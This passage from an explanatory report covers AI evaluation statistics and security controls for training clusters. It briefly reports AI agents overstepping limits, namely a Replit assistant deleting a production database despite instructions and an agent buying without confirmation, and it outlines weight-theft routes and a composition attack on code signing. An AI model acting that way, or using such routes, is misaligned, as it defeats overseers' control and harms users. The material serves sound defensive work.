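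| Regression tests | Answers before and after a change | Yes, if the change should not affect the model's arithmetic | CoRun, or a tested deterministic mode, on the test servers |
| Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities in the serving and training software | If training is unstable, or someone must be able to reconstruct the run | The same kernels and settings on both sides |
| Ordinary traffic | Quality and safety on average | No | Standard serving, with measured failure rates |

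To reproduce a bad answer after an incident, a company needs to have had deterministic mode on when the answer was generated. Otherwise, the original server added its numbers in an order that depended on other people's requests, and a deterministic replay may produce a good answer instead. A bank could set LLM-42's determinism flag for questions about loans and leave it off for questions about opening hours. For unflagged requests, the bank should save the answer along with the prompt, seed and software versions. An engineer can then feed the saved answer back through the model and see roughly how likely each token was, which is enough for most investigations. Verma's list of what to record for an exact replay is far longer, including the state of the cache and the other requests in the batch, and even recording everything on it doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

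**Regression tests** check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If an engineer rewrites the logging code, the model's answers should stay exactly the same, so on a repeatable server a single changed token reveals a bug. If the company retrains the model or replaces a kernel, the answers will change for legitimate reasons, so the company has to compare scores instead.

In reinforcement learning, a serving engine generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The training software recalculates the probability of every token, but it gets slightly different numbers because it adds in a different order. In effect, it is learning from the answers of a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected.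 It ran smoothly when they either made the two sets of numbers identical or added a standard statistical correction, so repeatability is one of two workable fixes. Xin and colleagues got every probability to match, which added 3% to the time per generated token and up to 18% to the time for a whole training step. That is a modest slowdown for a team that may later have to explain how its model learned something.

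Repeatable outputs matter little for ordinary traffic, because few users send the same request twice and compare the answers. An insurer might still ask for them so that two applicants with the same history get the same decision. Repeatable outputs wouldn't ensure this, because the applicants' names and addresses make the two prompts different. The insurer should put the decision rule in ordinary software and use the model to write the decision letter.

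## Setting pass criteria when results vary

Before running a statistical test, a company needs to set a pass criterion, a rule for which results count as success. A percentage alone isn't enough. If an evaluation team blocks every model that gives harmful answers to more than 1% of 1,000 test prompts, a model with a true rate of 1.5% will still pass by chance about 12% of the time.

### From "the safeguard works" to a rule

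Suppose a company says that its chatbot won't write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. Nobody can test "the safeguard works", but an assessor can test this:

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event to count | An answer that contains a usable phishing email, judged by a written grading guide |
| Population of inputs | Phishing requests that the abuse team logged in the past year, drawn at random, one per account |
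| Tolerated rate | Below 1% of answers |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Number of runs | 473 requests, one run each, with at most one failure |
| Action on failure | The head of evaluation blocks the release; the team repairs the model and tests it on fresh requests |

The event being counted needs a precise unit, such as a prompt or an answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, whose model card reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five answers to each prompt. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer is the one that matters to them, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

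The person who owns the risk should choose the tolerated rate separately for each kind of critical error, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes for software that reads financial documents. The owner can multiply the rate by traffic to estimate the number of failures. If the chatbot gets 10,000 phishing requests a month, a 1% rate means 100 usable phishing emails. If the owner finds that too many, they need a lower rate, which takes a longer test to verify.

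"95% confidence" means that a model at or above the tolerated failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a passing model is 95% likely to be safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test. The 5% is a convention, and Kaur would instead base the standard on how bad each kind of error would be. For example, a regulator might start from even odds that a model is safe and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, this regulator would need 915 runs with no failures before approving a release.

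### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. For a system that fails 2% of the time and a test of 50 cases:

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.364$$

The system passes about 36% of the time, so 50 clean cases are weak evidence.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a release gate that requires every safety case to succeed in all of three to five runs, while other rules require only a set pass rate, such as 95%. Even with the 100% requirement, a case that fails 2% of the time will pass all five runs about 90% of the time. The strength of such a gate depends mostly on the number of cases, so the rule should specify that number.

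To find out what a clean result does establish, the assessor looks for the failure rate $U$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-U)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 300 runs, $U$ is 0.0099, so zero failures in 300 runs bounds the rate just under 1% at 95% confidence. (299 runs would do.) Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. For a bound of 0.1%, the assessor solves for $n$ instead:

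$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2$$

That rounds up to 2,995 clean runs. An auditor who wants an outside authority for the method can cite ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples with no failures.

Small tests can only loosely bound a failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 components and correctly adds that the true rate could be as high as 13.9%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result on it cannot support a claim that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower.

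A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models. The table shows three rules that each exclude a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | More than 99% |

A model with half the maximum allowed failure rate still fails the shortest test nearly four times in five. A company that can afford more runs should use a longer test, because otherwise its staff will soon learn to treat a failed test as bad luck. It has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for 299 clean runs and switches to the 473-run rule after one failure, its chance of approving a model with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

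### Is the new version worse?

After an update, the company wants to know whether accuracy has fallen, for example from 90% to 88%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates the number of cases with a standard approximation for two proportions. One common form is:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The first $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The second $z$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

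$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.1056)}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}830$$

Each version therefore needs roughly 3,800 cases. With 500 cases each, the company would have about a 17% chance of noticing the fall.

The company needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the scores question by question, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, the company needs only about 1,900 questions. It should also correct for the number of comparisons, because with 20 independent benchmarks and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* includes standard corrections.

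The scores of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, vary a good deal between runs on the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two software frameworks on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs for each of twelve configurations. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0. In one pair of those runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task. At the typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement took nine full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement took 36.

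Other sources report the same problem. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the configuration of the test machines can move coding scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models. A company comparing two versions should therefore run both several times on the same setup.

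Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a bad idea if customers will use a higher one. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single run's score stays the same, and the company can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated answers.

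### Which questions is the score about?

Nine runs of the same 500 tasks can show that one agent is better at those tasks, but they can't show that it would be better at another 500. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider margins of error because they also account for chance in which questions the testers picked. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

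A pass criterion has to specify either benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression test on a fixed suite, but a promise to customers about their own requests requires generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which use all the results at once to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower margins of error. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, and the evaluator can check only some of them. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a related tool, HiBayES.

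The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, the reverse was true. A tester with the budget for more runs should probably add new questions for the first task and repeat existing ones for the second.

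### Ten runs of one prompt

The calculations for clean runs treat every run as a new case. A company that runs 30 prompts ten times each has 300 runs, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 runs are worth about 55. The bound after a clean result rises from 1% to roughly 5%. This is an approximation, and Kaur wants the final report to use a method that models the dependence directly. There is a further snag. A test with no failures gives the company no way to estimate the correlation, so it has to take a figure from an earlier test or assume a high one.

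Counting answers to paraphrases of one request, or to several questions about one text, as independent can make the margin of error too small. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports margins of error 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, the paper treats each question and all its paraphrases as one unit.

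The easiest remedy is to use each run on a different prompt, with prompts drawn from different sources. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a known dangerous prompt gets through.

### Attackers do not sample at random

A bound of 1% applies to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. To get a bound that applies to ordinary use, a company can draw test inputs from its own traffic.

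Pass criteria for attacks should count whole campaigns rather than single prompts, because attackers keep rewording a request until something succeeds. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A criterion could be "none of five independent teams, with 40 hours each, obtains a usable phishing email". The teams should also attack a model with a known weakness. If they can't break that one either, their failure against the new model is little evidence that the new model resists attack.

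How much five failed campaigns prove depends on one's assumptions. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so each failed campaign makes "unsafe" nine times less likely relative to "acceptable". But those rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Without them, the attackers' chance of success could still be as high as 45% after five failures out of five. The company should claim only that attackers of a stated skill failed in a stated time.

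### Imperfect graders

Companies often use a second language model to grade the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a sample of answers to measure the grader's two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the tolerated failure rate is $\alpha$, a model exactly at the limit will have this share of its answers flagged:

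$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

If a grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, a 1% limit on bad answers becomes a limit of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%, on flagged answers. Feng and colleagues lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. With 10,000 graded answers and human labels on 1,000 good and 100 bad ones, their formula sets it at about 2.1%. A flawless model would only just pass, because the grader would wrongly flag 2% of its answers.

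When failures are rare, it's therefore better for people to recheck every flagged answer, which at a flag rate of 2.88% means 288 answers out of 10,000. Rechecking removes the false alarms, but the grader still misses 10% of bad answers, so the company should lower its limit on confirmed failures from 1% to 0.9% and still leave a margin for chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that searches the web for more evidence when it is unsure and hands the case to a person if that doesn't help.

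Model graders' scores also vary between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that when a model graded the same saved transcripts three times, the scores of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. This check takes little effort, and any company that uses a model as a grader should run it.

### Retesting until it passes

A system that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 50 cases in a test. If the company runs the test up to three times and keeps the best result, the chance rises to 74%, and with up to five attempts it reaches 90%. This can happen without any dishonesty, as when an engineer blames a failure on a busy server, runs the test again and files the clean result.

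Drug manufacturers are also tempted to repeat a test until they get a pass. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, tells laboratories to investigate every failing result and to discard a result only if there is clear evidence of a laboratory error. According to PharmTech's *FDA's new guidance for industry*, the agency calls testing until a product passes "unscientific and objectionable" and wants laboratories that find no error to report all their results.

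AI developers can copy this almost word for word. A team can void a run because the grader crashed or someone used the wrong prompt file, but not because the score was bad. If a valid run fails, the team has to change the model and test it on new prompts, since a fix tuned to the old prompts may work only on those.

A company that expects to need several attempts can also divide the 5% risk equally among them in advance. With five attempts, each gets 1%, and the number of clean runs required per attempt rises from 299 to 459.

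*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible method for a related problem, putting an upper bound on the chance that the next session will produce a previously unseen kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can check after every session and stop testing once the bound is low enough. The bound excludes the kinds of failure already found, which the developer has to fix or measure separately.

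### Consistency as a separate criterion

Two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A company using the agent can keep it away from the case it always fails, but can't predict whether it will pass the 16 with mixed results.

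Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, measure reliability with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to rephrased requests and faulty tools, predictability (whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong) and safety. To measure how consistent the outcomes are, they run each task five times, take the share of successful runs $\hat p$, and average this over the tasks:

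$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1. One that succeeds four times in five gets only 0.36.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarised the results in March, when the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The published version covers 15 models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and its newest models date from mid-2026, so a company should measure its own agent instead of assuming the same pattern. It should run the consistency test even if accuracy has risen.

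How much consistency an agent needs depends on who checks its work. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% is the relevant figure when a programmer reviews each attempt and can ask for another, but a company that lets the agent work unattended should base its pass criterion on the 15.5%.

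### Failures that need a barrier outside the model

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. The company could tolerate the worst failures only at rates too low to verify by testing.

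Suppose the shop's assistant handles two million refund conversations a year, and the owner would accept one unapproved refund above the €500 limit every ten years. The tolerated rate is then one in 20 million conversations, and demonstrating it would take about 60 million test runs with no such refund.

A hard barrier is the right choice when the harm is severe or irreversible and ordinary software can recognise the action. Besides refunds and other customers' records, that covers at least these:

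- deletion of production data or its backups
- copying model weights, or changing the agent's own permissions
- commands to machinery that could injure someone

Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A database account without permission to delete would probably have prevented the first incident, and a payment page that requires the user's confirmation would probably have prevented the second.

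Dangerous text is harder to control, because no ordinary program can reliably recognise instructions for making a weapon. The company can add an output filter, but the filter will sometimes fail too. If the model complies with 1% of dangerous requests and the filter misses 5% of the resulting answers, 0.05% of dangerous requests succeed, provided the two fail independently. An attacker who asks for the answer in code may get past both, so the company has to test the model and filter together.

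Even then, testing may not be able to rule out harm at the rates that matter. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model causes harm at a given rate or at half that rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 prompts with no harmful result would less than double the odds of the lower rate. For harm that rare and serious, the company has to restrict access, either by offering the capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified or by not offering it at all. An assessor can test that restriction exactly by trying to use the capability from an unverified account.

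## Controls for training clusters

Ordinary software and hardware enforce most of the controls on a training cluster, so an assessor can test many of them exactly. But a large cluster moves data faster than standard security tools can inspect it, and because it fails often, operators must keep checkpoints that a thief would want.

### NIST's map of a cluster

The computing, storage, access and management zones on Guo and Tomlinson's map come from *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which drew the same four zones for scientific supercomputers.

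An AI cluster resembles a supercomputer but differs in ways that affect security. The largest AI sites are now much larger than the fastest supercomputers. AI clusters calculate with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which saves time and power but is less precise than the 32 or 64 bits used in physics simulations. They also take in huge amounts of data from outside, and many answer requests from the public. A half-trained model may already be worth stealing, which is rarely true of an unfinished climate simulation.

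Guo and Tomlinson's draft does not cover buildings, power, cooling or staff, which NIST is dealing with separately. A company that relied on the draft alone would have no plan for an intruder who switches off the cooling.

Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST has not yet issued a final version. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but according to Mondaq, parts of it may be included in procurement rules and contracts, as happened with SP 800-53.

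### Threats and controls in each zone

| Zone | Main threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Malicious software components; data left in a chip's memory; customers who break out of their own part of the machine; chips that miscalculate | Run only approved versions of software; clear accelerators between jobs; isolate customers; screen the chips |
| Storage | Poisoned training data; stolen or altered checkpoints | Record where data came from; hash and sign files; let only administrators log in to storage servers |
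| Access | Stolen passwords; floods of requests; large transfers out | Require a second login factor; limit the rate of outbound traffic; log every transfer |
| Management | Hijacked management controllers; altered firmware; administrators who abuse their access | Use a separate network; verify firmware at every start; require two people for dangerous commands |

In the computing zone, software changes quickly and comes from many places. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for training models. A cluster that automatically installs the newest versions can let in such a package within hours. Restricting installation to a list of approved versions, each with its hash, would probably keep it out, though the cluster would run slightly older software.

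Companies that share a cluster may also share its chips. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left, such as fragments of training data. The European standards body ETSI asks for isolation between users of shared accelerators in a new specification, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). An assessor can test the clearing by writing a known pattern into memory in one job and trying to read it in the next.

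Attackers can poison data before it reaches the storage zone. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* summarises advice from American security agencies on two such attacks. In one, a web address on a published list of training sources expires, and an attacker buys it and puts up new content. In the other, the attacker edits Wikipedia just before it takes one of its twice-monthly snapshots. If the publisher of the list recorded a hash for each page, the company can detect the first attack, because the new content won't match. Hashes don't help against the second, because the poisoned text was already there when Wikipedia took the snapshot.

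For training, the most important part of the access zone is the data transfer machine, which can move large files quickly in both directions. Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting its speed at high-security sites. The zone's AI gateway belongs mainly to the serving system.

The management zone deserves the most attention for its size. Every server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the server, update its firmware and change how it starts up. It works independently of the server's operating system. An attacker who takes over the controller may be able to plant code in the firmware, where it can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. The company should keep the controllers on their own network with a single, controlled access point. The servers should also check their firmware against a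 key in tamper-resistant hardware before they start.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, along with employees and contractors, as possible insiders. An agent that launches training jobs needs its own account with its own limits, and shouldn't use an engineer's.

### Borrowing from the supercomputer overlay

NIST already has a security overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234. It announced the final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on 4 May. The overlay starts from the moderate-impact baseline and adapts 60 controls. Guo and Tomlinson wrote their draft partly to prepare for similar guidelines for AI data centres. Until those exist, the overlay is the obvious reference.

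Many of the adaptations relax controls that would slow a supercomputer down. The reasons are sound for a university or a weather service, but some of them don't hold for training a valuable model. The relaxations in this table come from the public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). The last column is a judgement about frontier developers.

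| What the draft overlay allows | Reason | On a frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No backup of temporary "scratch" storage | Intermediate results change often and have little value | Checkpoints are intermediate results, and they need both backup and protection |
| Unencrypted traffic inside the machine | Encryption may be impractical at this speed; a private network can compensate | Acceptable for now in many clusters, but not against a hostile state |
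| Scanning one server out of many identical ones | Repeated scans waste time | Fine for finding outdated software, but it misses firmware that someone altered on a single server |
| Users' own programs, without an approved list | Scientists write new programs all the time | Acceptable for experiments, but not on machines that hold the weights |
| No regular integrity check of the whole file system | It holds too much data | Check every checkpoint and every approved dataset instead |

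Other parts apply well to training clusters. The draft restricts the management zone to administrators, who enter by a separate path from ordinary users. It prioritizes detailed logging in the management zone, then in the access zone, because a cluster can produce more log data than anyone can store. Guo and colleagues also recommend assessors who already know such systems. An assessor who has only seen office networks may well demand an antivirus scan of the entire file system, which could slow training for days without finding much.

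### What the general standards miss

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the main security standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre used only to train frontier models. The standards include SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. The paper concludes that they remain sound for their intended environments but were not written with AI training in mind. Three of the gaps it identifies matter most for training clusters.

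The first is internal traffic. A company normally puts firewalls at the border of its network and between its departments, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators. Each accelerator processes its own share of the data and then exchanges its corrections to the weights with the others, repeatedly for weeks. All of them may have to wait for the slowest, so a device that stopped to inspect each message would delay the whole run. Many clusters also have nowhere to put such a device. The company can still control which machines join the network and monitor how much each one sends. At the border, it can inspect a copy of the traffic while the original passes through, as Guo and colleagues suggest.

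The second gap is in the management controllers. A single hijacked controller is already a serious problem, and the same management software usually reaches all of them, so an attacker who gets into that software can spread through the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes treating the management network as "Tier-0", a term for the systems that control all the others, such as the one that issues everyone's passwords.

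Checkpoints also need controls because each one is both a recovery tool and a portable copy of the model. Engineers running the training job want many checkpoints in fast, easily accessible storage, while the security team wants few, with access restricted.

The think tank advises starting with SP 800-53's high-impact baseline and recording each control the cluster can't meet, along with what the company does instead. For example, if encrypting the traffic between accelerators would slow training too much, the entry in the control register might read "private network in a locked room, with an alarm on the cable ducts; review when the next chips arrive".

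For a frontier developer, starting from the high baseline seems better than starting from the supercomputer overlay's moderate baseline. Starting high means that someone has to justify each omitted control, whereas a team that starts from the moderate baseline may never notice what is missing. The developer can still use the overlay as a source of compensating controls and adopt them one at a time. A university that trains small models for research can reasonably start from the overlay.

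The gap analysis is based on documents and does not measure how often attacks succeed. But Guo and Tomlinson, working separately, also found a lack of established standards for AI data centres and identified many of the same weak points.

### Security Level 5

The protection a cluster needs depends on who might attack it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels for companies that hold valuable model weights, based on 38 ways of stealing them. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, and level 5 should stop the most capable states even when they make a theft their top priority. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at frontier companies doesn't reach level 5.

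*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a task force's draft of security controls for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to work. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that companies can reach security level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029.

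The design places locked-down "weight enclaves" inside a network that has no connection to the internet or to the rest of the company. The enclaves hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training. Researchers write and try out code in the outer network. To move it into an enclave, they must have it tested and cryptographically signed, and the accelerators run only code that has passed this process. Nobody can type new code directly into an enclave. Critical operations on the weights require two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

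Signing is vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. One approved program might copy numbers, another might compress them, and a third might write results to an output file. Each is harmless on its own, but an attacker who controls the server could run them in an order that sends out the weights. The proposed remedies are to have the chip accept only approved sequences, or to fuse many small operations into larger ones that someone has checked. It isn't yet clear that either would work for everything researchers need to do.

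The chips are another obstacle. The standard calls for accelerators that can block the host server from accessing their memory even when an attacker controls that server. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. A chip takes years to design, so a company that wants better protection in 2029 needs to negotiate with its supplier now.

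### Limiting how fast data can leave

The strongest idea in the standard is also the simplest. A piece of hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, whatever the software does. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabit per second a thief would need

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}}=8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 93\ \text{days}$$

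At 1 gigabit per second, the same theft takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Both rates are examples. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose its own rate according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

The bandwidth limit works because model weights are much larger than text outputs. If a token takes about four bytes, a link of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 30,000 tokens a second. That would be plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. To save bandwidth, the company can summarise results inside the enclave, or send only the model's final answer without its reasoning.

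A thief who rounds the weights to a quarter of their original size cuts the transfer from 93 days to 23, and the stolen model may still work quite well. Using two such exits doubles the speed. A company should therefore calculate how long it would take to send the smallest useful copy of the model through all exits combined, and compare that with how long the model will be worth stealing.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS that drew on consultations with 21 experts, describes three routes for stealing weights: the main network, the management network, and covert channels. Strictly limiting bandwidth on the main network achieves little if the management network has its own fast connection. The report calls weights "uniquely defensible" because a terabyte of data is too much for anyone to memorise. Bandwidth limits cannot, however, stop an employee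 from memorising a training method and leaving with it.

This control is also well suited to auditing. The auditor sends a large dummy file out of the enclave and times the transfer, and the result doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

### The conflict with training across several sites

Some companies train one model in several data centres at once because no single site has enough power. Microsoft, for example, links its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can work together almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The SL5 standard confines each weight enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data over the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

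Sites that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights, and a full set can be about as large as the model. At the example rate of 1 megabit per second, one exchange would take three months. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the corrections between sites once a day, but they call this idea speculative and acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule.

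They ask whether encrypted links could be made safe enough to relax it. The standard already requires ordinary traffic between buildings, outside the enclaves, to pass through two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. It is an open question whether that would hold against the attacker they describe. For now, a company that needs several sites for one training run probably has to accept a lower level of security or wait until it has a bigger site.

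Reaching level 5 security is mostly a problem for training clusters. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 design that uses one-way data links, for sites that only run finished models. RAND considers it possible to build this design today with proven technology.

Staff vetting and data screening are also open questions in the standard. Private companies can't vet staff as deeply as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. The standard requires companies to screen all outside data for poisoning and similar attacks, but it states that no existing detector is reliable against a skilled attacker. A company could therefore carry out every measure in version 0.1 and still be vulnerable to insiders and poisoned data.

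Few companies will attempt all of this soon. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk on a RAND standard for level 3, which may be a more realistic target for most developers. A bandwidth limit and a rule that only signed code runs next to the weights are worth having at any level.

### When hardware fails every day

A chip that silently produces wrong results is worse than one that visibly stops working, because the errors pass into the weights and from there into every later checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson list three kinds of defence against this silent data corruption and note that Google uses them together.

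One control is to have the software check its own calculations. It can compute the total of a large table of results in a second way that takes less computation, then compare the two totals. Rounding will keep them from matching exactly, so someone has to decide in advance how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

Screening is a more exact test, in which engineers take a chip out of the run for a few minutes and give it a calculation whose answer they know. A healthy chip running the same program in the same order should get the same result to the last bit, as Thinking Machines found, so one wrong bit is enough to fail the chip.

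A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. If a chip gets one calculation in 1,000 wrong at random, engineers need 2,995 test calculations to have a 95% chance of catching it. This is the same formula that gives the number of clean runs for a model. Real faults may also appear only when the chip is hot or handles particular numbers, so it makes sense to spread the tests over weeks and include the kind of arithmetic that training uses.

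The last defence is redundancy, in which two chips do the same work and software compares the results. Duplicating all the work would double the cost of training, so a company can instead repeat a small random sample of it. Sampling will eventually expose a chip that errs often but may miss one that erred only once.

Recovering from ordinary failures now takes less recomputation. If a server drops out during a step, the others can sometimes recompute only the missing part, so the run doesn't have to go back to the last checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson call this method dynamic replay. The run still needs checkpoints for larger failures.

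### Protecting checkpoints

Suppose a cluster fails four times a day badly enough that training has to restart from a checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, or two hours a day. Saving every ten minutes cuts the loss to 20 minutes a day, ignoring the time that saving takes, but creates 144 copies of the model a day instead of 24.

The company should delete most old checkpoints automatically. For example, the cluster might keep the latest five in fast storage, move one a week to a restricted archive, and erase the rest. The company should also encrypt the checkpoints with keys that the storage administrators don't hold, so that someone who steals a disk can't read them.

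Theft is only half the problem, since someone could also alter a checkpoint and let the run resume from it. The American agencies' advice that SC Media summarises includes hashes, digital signatures for trusted revisions during training, and a signed log to which people can add but from which they can't delete. Applied to checkpoints, that could work as follows:

1. The training software calculates a hash of each part of the checkpoint before writing it to storage.
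2. A separate program reads the stored files back and compares their hashes.
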